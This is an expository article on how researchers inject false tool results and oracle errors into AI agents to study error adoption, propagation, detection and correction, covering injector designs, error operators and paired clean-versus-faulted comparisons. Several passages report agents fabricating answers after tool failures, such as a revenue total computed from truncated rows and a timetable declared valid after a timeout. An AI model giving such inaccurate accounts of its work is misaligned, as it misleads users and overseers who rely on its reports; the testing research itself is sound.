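# Simulated tool and oracle errors: how researchers study the way AI systems propagate and correct mistakes

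## Tools, oracles and injected errors

Simulated tool and oracle errors are false information that researchers deliberately put into what an AI system receives from outside itself. A language model on its own only produces text, but in many applications it also sends requests to other software, such as a calculator, a database or a search service, and builds on what comes back. Some systems also submit their work to a verifier that marks it right or wrong. Any of these sources can return something false. To study how a system handles such errors, researchers replace a correct result with an incorrect one, record the change, and trace its effects on the system's later steps. Most experiments on current systems date from 2026, but the method is decades older than language models.

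### One wrong product in an invoice

Suppose a small firm uses a language model to draft its invoices. A customer owes for 37 hours of work at $24 an hour, plus 20 per cent tax, and the model has access to a calculator. The calculator is a *tool*, an external function that the model can call. A *tool call* is a request that gives the tool's name and the input for it. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025), an early fault-injection study of such systems, describes the loop around these calls. At each step the model picks a tool and writes its input, the tool runs, and the output goes back to the model. The loop stops when the model has enough information to answer the user. A language model that works this way is an *agent*.

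An AI agent sends 37 × 24 to a calculator. The calculator computes 888, but an experimenter has added a few lines of code that change the first digit before the result reaches the agent. The agent receives 988 and continues its task.

| Step | Clean run | Run with the injected error |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's request | 37 × 24 | 37 × 24 |
| Result the agent reads | 888 | 988 |
| Tax at 20 per cent | $177.60 | $197.60 |
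| Total on the invoice | $1,065.60 | $1,185.60 |

The *clean run* is the same task with nothing falsified, and it supplies the comparison. The other column is a *triggered run*, because the false number actually reached the model. (An experimenter can prepare an error that never takes effect, for instance because the agent does the sum without the calculator.)

988 is a *silent error* because it arrives promptly, as a number, with no warning. A timeout notice or a refusal of access would have been an *explicit error*. The names vary between papers. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls explicit errors loud and silent errors quiet, while *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) uses "signalled" and "unsignalled".

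The $120 overcharge arises in stages. The first is *adoption*, when the agent treats 988 as a fact. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as adopting a falsehood if at least one message, tool call or handoff relies on the false value, or on something derived from it, as the operative fact of the task. Charging $197.60 in tax is therefore adoption, even if the agent never prints the number 988. Dividing 988 by 24 to check whether the result is 37 doesn't count, because the agent is only testing the value. *Propagation* is the spread of the error to later results, from the product to the tax, then to the total and perhaps to the firm's accounts.

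The agent could easily have caught this error using only the original request, since 40 hours at $24 would come to $960 and 37 hours therefore cannot come to $988. *Detection* means that the agent treats the result as a problem, and *correction* means that it goes on to restore the right value. Either can occur without the other. An agent may remark that the figure looks high and bill it anyway. It may also call the calculator again for an unrelated reason, receive 888 this time, and send a correct invoice without having noticed the error. Kraishan therefore records separately whether an agent treats a result as a problem, whether its next action differs from the one that failed, and whether the task ends in the same state that the model reaches on a clean run. A single success-or-failure score would not distinguish an agent that never noticed the error from one that noticed it but found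 no way around it, and the two need different fixes.

An experiment needs a source whose answers it treats as correct, called the *oracle*, even when the answer is as easy to check as 888. The word comes from software testing. In a 1981 passage reproduced on the software-testing site DevelopSense, William Howden defined a test oracle as an external mechanism for checking a program's output, which could be a table, a hand calculation or an informal description of the design. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge whether the behaviour is correct.

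In experiments on AI systems, an oracle can belong to the experimenter or to the system under study. The experimenter's oracle is hidden from the agent and used for grading, and it holds the value 888. The system's oracle might be a program that compares each draft invoice with the time sheet and returns "pass" or "fail" to the agent. The experimenter can falsify the system's oracle but must leave the grading oracle alone, because the results are measured against it. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses terms from decision theory for the two errors a checker can make, a miss and a false alarm. Passing the invoice for $1,185.60 would be a miss, and rejecting the one for $1,065.60 would be a false alarm.

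### The injected error, the model's own mistake and the final failure

A wrong invoice alone doesn't reveal where the error arose. The agent might have typed 37 × 42 instead of 37 × 24, in which case the calculator would have correctly returned 1,554. Or the agent might have received the right answer, 888, and copied it as 898. Agents often make such mistakes even when their tools work. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), whose main experiment gave models a broken calculator, attributes bad tool results to wrong inputs, missing or wrong context, or faults in the tool itself. A malformed input, such as the letter x where the program expects a multiplication sign, usually produces an error message, while a fault in the tool usually does not.

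How much this matters can be seen in the figures of Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*. The study ran the same model on the same task with and without an injected error, for 1,085 such pairs across seven models, on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. With the error in place, 74.5 per cent of the runs ended wrong. That sounds like a devastating effect until one looks at the clean runs, 52.4 per cent of which ended wrong as well. The error added 22 percentage points, and the larger part of the failure rate was there before anyone injected anything. (Gurram changed an argument on its way into the tool, for instance asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London, and did not falsify the output. The need for a clean run is the same in both designs.)

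The final failure also needs its own measurement, since a wrong value does not always do damage. Sun and colleagues write the tool's output as *o* and the correct output as *o*\*, and count an error as critical to the task only when the distance between the two exceeds a threshold:

*d*(*o*, *o*\*) > ε

Beyond that threshold the final result gets worse. If the firm had only wanted to know whether the job came to more than $500, the agent would have accepted the wrong figure, 988 instead of 888, and still given the right answer.

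Engineers who study computer reliability have long had terms for these distinctions. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, distinguish faults, errors and failures. A later presentation by Laprie, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, links them in a chain in which a fault becomes active as an error, the error propagates until it causes a failure, and that failure is in turn a fault for whatever depends on the failed part. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, apply the scheme to agents. They study the exchange of tool calls and results between the agent and the server that runs the tools. A wrong result there is a failure of the server and, from the agent's side, an external fault. This is why much of the literature uses the term "injected faults"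 for what could more plainly be called injected errors.

### Why researchers falsify results instead of waiting for failures

Although real tools fail all the time, researchers also inject errors so that they know what the tool should have returned, which an observer of a natural failure often cannot determine. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built tasks on a real file system, real databases and a local web server, each with an answer that a machine can check. In one run, a truncated read returned half of the rows in a table. The agent summed those rows and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the answer was $48,750. The report would have passed for a success if the correct answer had not been known. Kaynar and colleagues classify such a result as a *fabrication*, a specific answer that the agent asserts as fact although it is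 wrong or unsupported. If the agent had reported that it could not obtain the figure, they would have counted an *honest failure*, which a reader of the report can at least act on.

Injection also lets researchers control when an error occurs. In the same experiments, each task specifies a tool and, optionally, part of the request, and the error takes effect at the first matching call, so different models encounter it at the same defined call. Researchers can't control the timing of natural failures this way, and often can't reproduce them. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a study of the widely used standard for connecting models to tools, found that many failures cannot be reproduced from the symptom alone, because the relevant details are spread across the host program, the server's launch settings, software versions and the returned data.

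Injecting errors also lets researchers control how often they occur. A calculator that errs once in a million calls would take a very long time to study. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets the chance of an error between 0 and 0.5 for each eligible tool step. If the draws are independent, a chance of 0.1 per step gives a ten-step task about a 65 per cent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

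When researchers choose how often errors occur, the experiment doesn't measure how often they occur in service. A result such as "the agent adopted 40 per cent of the false values" describes only what happens once a false value has arrived, so the frequency of false values in service must be measured separately.

### From circuit pins to language models

The engineers who developed fault injection knew this limit. They were testing computers that had to keep working when parts of them broke, but breakages were too rare to make testing the coping mechanisms easy. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, described a general method and a tool, MESSALINE, that forced faults onto the pins of circuits in a working prototype. They tried it on part of a computerised railway interlocking system, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, and on a communication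 system from the European Delta-4 project. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, then worked out how to estimate the dependability of the whole system by combining the results of such tests with the rate at which faults occur.

By 1997, when Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer published their survey *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, fault-injection systems had a standard form. An injector introduces faults from a library while the target system runs commands from a workload generator, and a monitor collects the results. Most of the precautions in today's agent experiments have a precedent in these systems. MESSALINE had a device at each injection point to sense whether the fault had become active, the same idea as identifying triggered runs in agent experiments. A Swedish system called FIST put a small computer in a vacuum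 chamber, exposed one of its two processors to heavy-ion radiation and used the other as a reference, much as an agent experiment uses a clean run. Tests with Xception, a Portuguese tool, also found silent errors. For certain parts of a processor, up to 73 per cent of injected faults led to wrong results that no detection mechanism caught. Hsueh and colleagues noted that the method suits only the faults that the experimenter emulates and cannot provide the mean time between failures.

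Simulated oracles work on the same principle but are simpler. The experimenter's program has the correct yes-or-no answer and returns the opposite with a set probability, called the *flip rate*, which lets the experimenter control how reliable the verifier or labeller is. Learning theorists have long used imaginary oracles of this kind to study how much a learner can learn from a source that is sometimes wrong.

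A language-model agent is an unusual target for injected errors because it interprets a number before using it. An ordinary billing program that receives 988 multiplies it by 1.2, unless a programmer has written a check that rejects it. An agent's response is much less fixed in advance. It may accept 988, recalculate, invent a reason why the figure is plausible, or ask the user. Kraishan observes that older research on injected errors measured recovery but not awareness, because conventional software has none, whereas an agent's output includes some interpretation of the situation. Researchers can therefore study whether an agent detects an error, although its stated interpretation is imperfect evidence. Kraishan also cites earlier work in which a model's written reasoning never mentioned the cue that had driven its answer.

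An agent also decides for itself which tools to call, so it may never call the broken one. In the classical set-up, a generator under the experimenter's control issues the commands. Iannillo saw the effect of this difference when he made tools hang without ever replying, in small tasks such as splitting a restaurant bill. Of 45 such runs on three OpenAI models, 15 still ended correctly, and in all 15 the agent had not called the blocked tool. Counting these runs as recoveries would be a mistake because the agents never encountered the fault.

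Agents can also differ in when, or whether, they see contrary evidence. After reading the incorrect figure 988, one agent may repeat the calculation before it writes the invoice, another only after sending it, and a third never. All three might bill $1,185.60, but only the first would have seen the correct figure beforehand. He and colleagues therefore argue that an experimenter cannot tell from the final outcome whether an agent disregarded contrary evidence, and has to establish when that evidence became visible in each run.

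Most of the 2026 papers set out to learn what models do with a falsehood. An experiment's results bear on that question only if it controlled for whether the false result reached the agent, whether anything else changed along with it, and how often the task would have gone wrong anyway. It would still be unclear whether an agent that accepts an injected 988 would also accept the errors that a real billing service produces unaided. Hardware engineers faced a similar question, and in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003) compared the erroneous behaviour that four fault injection techniques induced in the same computer system.

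## How a tool's output is falsified

An experimenter can change a calculator's 888 to 988 with a few lines of code, but must first decide which of the agent's calls will go wrong, what the false result will look like, and whether the agent will get the same one if it repeats the call. The code that makes the change, called the injector, must then return the altered result in the tool's usual format and record what it did. Experiments on "tool errors" can differ on all of these points, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing them.

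### Choosing the call

An injector can falsify a call only if the agent makes it. In 118 of the 2,100 runs for which Kaynar and colleagues had planned an error, the agent never made the targeted call. Kraishan had the same problem more often. In that study, a timeout or corrupted value could affect any tool, so the injector used the first eligible call from a set step onwards (half the number of user messages in the task, rounded down). Timeouts took effect in 99 per cent of trials and corrupted values in 97 per cent. A missing tool or renamed parameter had to involve one particular tool, which Kraishan picked from the benchmark's reference solution, a list of calls that solves the task. Missing tools took effect in only 71 per cent of trials and renamed parameters in 74 per cent.

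Reference solutions can also be wrong. Gurram audited a benchmark of simulated tools and found that the stored list of calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 checkable tasks, most often by naming a different product. An injector that relies on such a list might wait for a call that no competent agent would make.

The position of the falsified call also matters, because an early error can spread to more later steps but gives the agent more time to discover it. In Kraishan's study, the errors occurred at a median of step 3, in tasks whose reference solutions had a median of seven calls.

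Some experimenters leave the choice to chance. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* uses a random draw at each eligible step, with a seed that depends on the task, the trial, the step and other factors. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of unreliable tools, derives the choice from the task, the tool's name and the position of the call. Both methods give different tasks different patterns of errors and let the experimenter reproduce each pattern.

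### The operators

An *error operator* is the rule that turns a correct result into a faulty one. Here are the common operators, applied to the invoice for 37 hours of work at $24 an hour.

| Operator | Correct result | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Changed digit | 888 | 988 |
| Changed sign | Account balance: 240 | Account balance: −240 |
| Negated statement | "The customer has paid the deposit." | "The customer has not paid the deposit." |
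| Substituted field | Rate: 24, currency: USD | Rate: 24, currency: EUR |
| Truncated rows | Mon 8, Tue 9, Wed 10, Thu 10 | Mon 8, Tue 9 |
| Type violation | Hours: 37 | Hours: "thirty-seven" |
| Error message | 888 | "Error: permission denied" |
| Delay | 888, at once | 888, after 30 seconds |
| No response | 888 | Nothing, and the call never ends |
| False success notice | "Invoice saved", and the file exists | "Invoice saved", but there is no file |

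Researchers have to decide how far off a false number should be. An agent can catch 988 with a rough estimate, but it would have to redo the multiplication to catch 889. Iannillo therefore built two kinds of wrong answer into ChaosLLM. The subtle kind adds a small random offset to a number or edits a single character of a text, while the crude kind returns obvious garbage of the right data type. Kraishan changed numbers by 20 to 60 per cent.

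Substituting a field leaves the rest of the record unchanged, which may reveal the error. One of He and colleagues' operators moves the return date of a flight reservation earlier but leaves the outbound date unchanged, so an agent that compares the two can notice the error. Other operators flip the category of a payment method or swap the option a customer chose for an ordered item. The swapped option is harder to catch because the agent has to identify the item's product record before it can compare the two.

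Truncation is unusual because everything the agent reads is true. If a tool returns only Monday's 8 hours and Tuesday's 9, both figures are correct, but the agent may wrongly conclude that there are no other days. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, includes the extreme case, an empty result with no error message. It also has operators that return an outdated value, make two tools return conflicting results, or return the answer to a different question from the one the agent asked.

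The software around a model may reject a result with a type violation or a renamed field before it reaches the model. The wording of an error message matters because it partly determines what an agent does next. Kaynar and colleagues use messages from real components, such as "database is locked" from the SQLite database program.

The effect of a delay depends on whether it exceeds the time the agent's software waits for a result. MCP-Injector, the program used in the study by Iannillo and colleagues, delays a result by 30 seconds where the software allows 60, so the correct answer still arrives. In Iannillo's earlier experiments, which also had a limit of 60 seconds, all 45 runs with a slow tool ended correctly. *AgentCheck* delays the result past the limit, so the agent doesn't receive it in time. If a tool never responds, only the agent's own time limit can end the wait.

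To create a false success notice, He and colleagues block the tool's action rather than just edit its output. They intercept a request to change a flight reservation, leave the stored reservation as it was, and return the usual "status: success". Every other operator in the table misinforms the agent about a fact or withholds one, but this one misleads the agent about what it has done. As a result, a customer may turn up for a flight that nobody booked.

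### How long the error lasts

An agent that doubts a tool's output can call the tool again, but whether this helps depends on the *persistence* of the error. Kraishan's errors occurred once and later calls behaved normally, so the agent always had a way to recover. Iannillo's lasted for the whole run, though he remarked that most incidents in real services are brief. Kaynar and colleagues vary persistence by type of error. A timeout, a network error or a locked database clears with a probability of one half on each retry, while a missing permission or a truncated result comes back every time. If the retries are independent, one timeout in eight persists through three retries. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the web page of a fault-injection package, describes another pattern, a burst in which the first three calls fail and later ones succeed. This imitates a service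 that briefly rejects requests from a client that has sent too many.

For a silent error, the experimenter also has to decide whether the tool returns the same false output when called again. If a calculator returns 988 and then 788 for the same request, the inconsistency shows that something is wrong, but a second 988 looks like confirmation. Kaynar and colleagues repeat the same corruption on every retry of a malformed result. Errors caused by a stale record or a programming mistake would also persist, so calling the same tool again would not reveal them.

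### MCP-Injector, call by call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for the messages in which an agent's software requests a tool and the server that runs the tool returns a result or an error. MCP-Injector sits between the two. It behaves like a tool server towards the agent and like an agent towards the real server, so neither needs any changes. Each call goes through four stages, which Iannillo and colleagues call observe, decide, act and record. In simplified form:

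```
held = none
for each tool call:
  OBSERVE  read the tool name, arguments and context
  DECIDE   if held is none:
             held = weighted random draw of (operator, schedule)
           permanent or transient schedule: fire = yes
           intermittent schedule:           fire = yes with probability a
  ACT      not fire:       result = real result
           error message:  result = error (real tool not called)
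           no response:    result = none, agent keeps waiting
           delay:          wait 30 seconds, result = real result
           other operator: result = operator(real result)
  RECORD   if fire: write a log entry
  pass the result, if any, to the agent
  transient schedule: held = none
  intermittent schedule, from its second call on:
           held = none with probability d
```

Six operators alter a tool's results, and a seventh setting passes them through unchanged for comparison. The operator is drawn at random, with weights taken from failure reports on public MCP software.

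| Operator in MCP-Injector | What it does |
|---|---|
| Minor mistake | Selects each word with probability 0.08 and changes one character in it |
| Incorrect output | Selects each word with probability 0.35 and replaces it with a random value of the same type |
| Invalid output | Converts the result to a type that the tool's specification does not allow |
| Explicit error | Returns an MCP error message |
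| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds |
| Silent drop | Never responds |

Iannillo and colleagues kept the replacement probability for incorrect output well below 1 because software usually cannot parse a completely garbled response, which would then count as invalid output rather than incorrect output. The two operators for wrong content work word by word, regardless of what the words mean for the task. Unless the program forces at least one change, "minor mistake" leaves a one-word result such as 888 intact 92 per cent of the time, and a ten-word result 43 per cent of the time (0.92¹⁰). In a long result, it may alter only words that the agent doesn't need. The paper acknowledges that MCP-Injector also has no operator for truncated results, omitted parts or changed field names.

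A *transient* error affects one call and then resets, while a *permanent* error persists. MCP-Injector makes its first draw at the first tool call of a run, and in the published experiment every entry applied to all tools. A permanent "incorrect output" therefore corrupted every result the agent received from then on. Because each task used a single server, this resembles a server that is broken throughout, and the experiment is less informative about a server with one bad tool among several good ones.

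The *intermittent* schedule was meant to imitate a tool that alternates between a faulty state and a working one. If the tool enters the faulty state with probability *a* per call and leaves it with probability *d*, the long-run share of faulty calls is

*a* / (*a* + *d*)

For delays, Iannillo and colleagues set *a* to 0.0975 and *d* to 0.3, which gives 24.5 per cent. But according to their appendix, the program they released works differently. It keeps an intermittent error active for about 4.3 calls on average (1 + 1/*d*) and injects it on each of these calls with probability *a*. This produces an average of 0.42 delays per episode, and the other intermittent errors are even rarer, so most episodes have no error. Of the 1,905 errors in the log, 6 were intermittent. Someone who knew only the schedule's name and formula would have expected many more, which is a good reason for an injector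 to log what it did as well as its settings.

### Other places to inject an error

MCP-Injector intercepts the exchange between agent and tool, and its content operators alter the tool's response before it reaches the agent. This works well for simulating wrong values, outdated data and missing rows. The tool's records remain intact, so an agent may still get the correct data another way. If one tool returns a false balance, a second tool that reads the same account will return the correct one unless the experimenter falsifies that too. Changing responses one at a time is therefore a poor way to simulate a corrupted database, where every tool would return the same wrong figure.

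Gurram's injector instead changed one of the *arguments* of the call after the model had written them, replacing it with a wrong but valid value, such as another patient's identifier, a related drug, or a date 180 days away. The tool then returned a correct result for the wrong query. This imitates software that looks up the wrong customer or city, but it cannot imitate a tool that miscalculates. If the tool changes records, the injection can do real damage, such as deleting the wrong calendar event. The agent has no chance to reject the changed argument and can only notice that the result doesn't fit. Gurram logged both the arguments the model wrote and those the tool executed. Without the first record, the injected error would look like the model's own mistake.

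An experimenter can also change the *hidden state* of the environment, the files and records that the agent cannot see until a tool reads them. The suppressed flight change is one example. Kaynar and colleagues removed all access permissions from a file before the run started, so the refusal came from the operating system. In one arm of the experiment, they allowed the agent to repair the file by restoring its permissions. An agent cannot make such a repair when an injector merely inserts the words "permission denied" into a response. The drawback is that real components can fail only in certain ways. A working database won't return a plausible wrong sum, so the experimenter has to falsify a record or alter the response instead.

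The fourth place is the *model's own API response*, the message that the model's provider sends to the agent's software. AgentChaos intercepts this message and can replace it with a server error or empty text, cut it off at 30 per cent of its length, garble its characters, or put wrong values into the model's tool call. Its 65 ready-made configurations imitate an overloaded provider, a safety filter that blocks an answer, or a response that hits its length limit. They are not suited to studying trust in tools, because the altered text appears to be the model's own words. An agent that continues from half a plan has failed to notice damage to its own output, but this does not show whether it would have believed a false result from a calculator.

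### Checking that the error is false, plausible and relevant

Before collecting any data, Kraishan ran a self-test on every task. The test confirmed that the clean condition never produced an injected error, that each error fired exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that corruption changed the returned value but not its data type or the stored state. The only exception was an empty result, which has no content to corrupt, so the injector returned placeholder text instead. This happened in 2 of the 374 corruption trials analyzed.

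A changed result is not always false. If a time sheet reads "at least 30 hours" and the injector changes it to "at least 20 hours", the statement is still true of someone who worked 37. Rounding a number or reordering a list may also leave a result true. The experimenter therefore has to know the underlying fact, not just the original text. This is easiest with tools that always return the same result for the same request. Gurram replayed 10,396 logged results through the simulated tools and reproduced all of them, so the correct answer to a falsified call was always available.

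He and colleagues first identify the exact fact to falsify. Each case specifies an item, one of its attributes and the relevant state, such as the return date of a particular reservation, along with the false value and the true value in the authoritative record. To stay plausible, the altered result must keep the tool's format, valid identifiers and everything else unrelated to the error.

Relevance is the hardest of the three to automate because whether a fact matters depends on what the user wants. For its plausible errors, *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* requires a replacement that is valid in form but violates the task's success criterion. In a study by He and colleagues, human reviewers judged whether each falsified fact mattered to its task, without seeing how the tested agents had behaved. After the final review, the researchers replaced 16 of the cases in which the injector had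 changed an ordered item's option.

Even a well-chosen error may have no effect in a particular run. The truncation operator of Kaynar and colleagues was applied in 307 runs, but in 84 of them it changed nothing because the call had returned a single row, an error, or a web response without numbers to alter. They kept these runs in their results, which probably makes truncation look less harmful than it is. An injector that saves the results from before and after the change can detect such cases by comparing them. *Beyond Function Calling* requires its faulty tools to record each injection without overwriting the original data.

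The agent must not see the saved original, because it would reveal the correct answer. He and colleagues therefore keep the injection log and the true state of the records separate from the messages the model can read. The log shows that the injector made the change, but only the message history shows that the false result reached the agent. By this standard, 1,189 of their 1,191 runs were triggered.

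### Falsehoods written by a language model

All the operators so far apply a fixed rule to a correct result, so the correct answer remains known, but the altered text can be clumsy. If a search tool returns three paragraphs about a company and a rule negates one sentence, the other sentences may still imply the original claim. A language model could rewrite the whole passage around a false claim so that it reads naturally, but the experimenter then has to trust that the model wrote something false and finished the rewrite.

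*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a case in which falsification failed. The study concerned language models that act as judges, and much of it used pairs of answers, one correct and one that a model had written to be wrong. Ballı accidentally limited one of the models that wrote the wrong answers in Turkish to five tokens (words or word fragments), a limit meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts. As a result, 81 per cent of its "wrong answers" were the opening of a pleasantry such as "of course", 12 per cent were copies of the correct answer, and the rest were other useless fragments.

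None of this was apparent from the scores. One judge scored 64 per cent on the Turkish items and 96 per cent on the English ones, which looked like a weakness in Turkish. The gap appeared with both 50 and 500 items. When a different model wrote the wrong answers, the judge's score rose to 100 per cent, and Ballı took this for a real interaction between the two models. Ballı found the explanation only after reading the items. With the length limit corrected, the judge scored 100 per cent on the first model's items as well.

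Ballı then tested a similar fault using a script that was supposed to replace the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences but was set to skip 20 of them. Automatically comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20 skips with no false alarms. This is strong evidence that the comparison catches skipped changes, but it doesn't show whether it catches changes that leave a sentence true, like the one from "at least 30 hours" to "at least 20". Ballı also concedes that falsehoods generated mechanically can be unnatural and cover only the types of error that somebody thought to program.

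For model-written falsehoods Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each condition before computing any statistics. To find at least one faulty item with confidence *C* when a share *p* of the items is faulty, a reader needs

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

items. At 99 per cent confidence that means 13 items if 30 per cent are faulty, but 44 if 10 per cent are. The recommended sample would have exposed Ballı's own problem at once, since every item was faulty. It is much weaker against occasional lapses. If one item in twenty is faulty, someone who reads 20 items has about a 64 per cent chance of seeing even one.

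An experimenter can also combine the two methods. *Beyond Function Calling* includes a prompt that asks a model to rewrite a complete tool program with faults in it. The rewritten program then produces errors by rule, and the experimenter can test it like any other code. The prompt forbids presenting a hard failure as a success, so the benchmark leaves out false success notices. For prose, an experimenter could choose the false value by rule, say a founding date of 1998 instead of 1989, and let a model write only the text around it. A simple search would confirm that the passage contains 1998 and not 1989, but somebody would still have to read it for details that imply the true date, such as a tenth anniversary in 1999.

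## Isolating and repeating the effect of one error

An agent may handle the same task differently on a second attempt, so if a run with an injected error ends worse than a clean run, the error may not be the cause. Researchers therefore run many tasks both with and without the error and compare the outcomes.

### The paired effect

The *paired effect* of an injected error is the outcome of a task with the error minus the outcome of the same task without it, averaged over tasks and repetitions. For *n* tasks,

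Δ = (1/*n*) Σ (*E*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ)

where *E*ᵢ is the average outcome of task *i* over its runs with the error, and *C*ᵢ is the average over its clean runs. The outcome can be a score, or simply 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent completes a task in three of four clean runs but in only one of four runs with the error, that task contributes 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

Iannillo and colleagues calculated this difference for every combination of task, random seed, model and agent framework, 450 pairs in all. On a ten-point scale of task completion, the average fell from 8.08 to 3.23, a paired effect of −4.85. Gurram counted wrong answers instead of successes, so the increase of 22 percentage points in that study is also a loss in performance.

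Comparing runs of the same task with and without the error controls for task difficulty. The comparison isolates the error's effect only if the runs match in everything else the experimenter controls, including the task wording, the model and its settings, the tools and their data, the time limit and the grading method. The agent's behavior after the error must be free to vary because that is what the experiment measures. If the agent distrusts the erroneous result and makes five extra calls, those calls are part of the effect.

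### Null injectors and fresh environments

The injector might slow the tools down or reformat their results even when it doesn't change the values. A run with errors would then differ from a run without the injector because of these side effects as well as the errors. MCP-Injector therefore has a *null injector*, a setting that passes every result through unchanged. Iannillo and colleagues ran each task without the injector, with the null injector, and with errors, and they measured the effect of the errors by comparing the last two runs.

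They also checked whether the null injector did any harm, using three quality scores for each of six combinations of model and framework. None of the 18 differences was significant after correcting for the number of tests, although one combination came close enough that they don't rule out a slight effect. Non-significant results don't prove that there is no effect, but the largest average shift was 0.55 points, which is small compared with 4.85. Gurram used a stricter procedure, an *equivalence test*, to compare simulated with real tools. In this test, the researcher sets the largest acceptable difference in advance and has to show that the true difference is probably smaller. Gurram set it at ten percentage points. The same test would suit null injectors.

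A null injector can't expose a side effect that occurs only when a result changes. For example, MCP-Injector adds a header to its falsified responses so that logging software can distinguish them from real failures. If a header like this reached the model, it would reveal the error, but the null condition would show no problem.

Runs can also contaminate each other through the environment. If an agent changes a customer's address in the clean run, the faulted run starts with different data. Kaynar and colleagues create a fresh directory with new files and databases for every run, and their local web server always gives the same response to the same request. In Gurram's simulated calendar, sessions running at the same time shared one store, so one agent's appointment could occupy a slot that another agent needed. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, a 2026 study that reruns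 agents from saved states, checks whether it has restored the tools' state correctly, but the check covers only the fields that the researchers thought to list.

### Replaying a run with one changed response

An experimenter can't reset a live service, and its data may change between the clean run and the faulted one. *AgentCheck*, published in July 2026, avoids these problems by recording the tool responses during the clean run. It stores each response under the tool's name, the arguments and the call number. It then runs the agent on the same task again, answers its calls from the recording, and changes exactly one response. To test a fix, a developer can add a third run that repeats the same error with the fix in place.

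In one of its scenarios, a user asks for the current population of India. The correct tool response gives about 1.43 billion for 2024, and the falsified one gives 1.21 billion, labelled with the year 2011. Three of the five agent configurations reported the 2011 census figure as current, while two gave the newer number. In another scenario, a tool for checking an automated job's timetable timed out, and an agent running Llama 3.3 still claimed that the timetable was valid. In the third run, software around the tool repeated the call after the same timeout, and the agent received an actual result from the check.

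The five configurations passed between 77 and 105 of the 120 scenarios, and all of them did worst when a tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without an error message. The pass criteria, such as whether the agent admits that a call failed, apply to the run with the error, so these counts don't measure the difference between that run and the clean one. The clean run supplies the recording and shows where the agent's behaviour began to differ.

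A recording contains only the calls that the agent made in the clean run, but a sensible reaction to a false result often involves a new call. For example, an agent might divide 988 by 24 to see whether it gets 37, and the recording would have no result for that division. *AgentCheck* sends later calls to the real tools once the agent has departed from its earlier path. This lets the agent make new checks, but it may receive Monday's recorded balance followed by Tuesday's live one, which can differ for reasons unrelated to the injected error. A live call can also change real data, so the paper recommends read-only or isolated servers.

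*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark that replays tasks from recordings, returns an error message when a call has no recorded counterpart, and an agent that takes an entirely new route fails the task. Using recordings keeps scores comparable, because a score from live tools would depend on the day of the test. But returning an error for unrecorded calls would be a bad rule for an experiment with injected errors, because an agent that checked 988 would run into a second error that an agent that believed it would avoid. The experiment would then penalise checking, which is the behaviour it was supposed to detect.

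A third approach is to replay only what came before the intervention. SymTrace, a system that Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Repair or Resample?*, records both the model's outputs and the tools' responses. It feeds these back to the agents' software up to a chosen point, stopping if any request doesn't match the record, and then lets everything run live. The history before the intervention is therefore the same in every repetition. The experimenter must still be able to reset or restore the environment, because the live tools have to continue from the right state. Gurram's deterministic simulators and the sandbox of Kaynar and colleagues avoid the problem of missing recordings because they can answer any call the agent makes.

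Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a recording stops matching a live agent, using agents that repaired software by typing commands. Gonuguntla repeated the recorded commands in a fresh environment up to 30 or 70 per cent of the way through a run, then let a model continue live. All but one of 708 branches reproduced the recorded return codes exactly. But even when the same model continued and nothing had changed, the smaller of the two models departed from its recorded commands in 90 to 96 per cent of cases, and the larger one in about half. From the earlier starting point, the smaller model followed the recording for, on average, only the first 27 per cent of its remaining steps. The first difference between a clean run and a faulted one may therefore have nothing to do with the error.

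### Repeatable errors and variable agents

Researchers often describe an injector as reproducible because it uses a fixed *seed*, a number that determines a sequence of random draws. But the same seed can produce different errors, because the agent's choices determine which call each draw applies to. Suppose the draws make the third call fail. In one run, the third call multiplies the hours by the rate. In another, the agent looks up the customer's address first, so the third call fetches the rate. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this limit by describing their schedule as deterministic given the seed and the agent's history of tool calls.

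An agent can behave differently from one run to the next even when the error is the same. To reduce this variation, experimenters usually set the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word. This doesn't guarantee identical output, because a server that processes requests in batches can introduce small numerical differences, and a single different word early on can change everything after it. Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini twice under identical conditions at temperature zero and found that the correctness of the answer differed between the two runs in about 15 per cent of cases.

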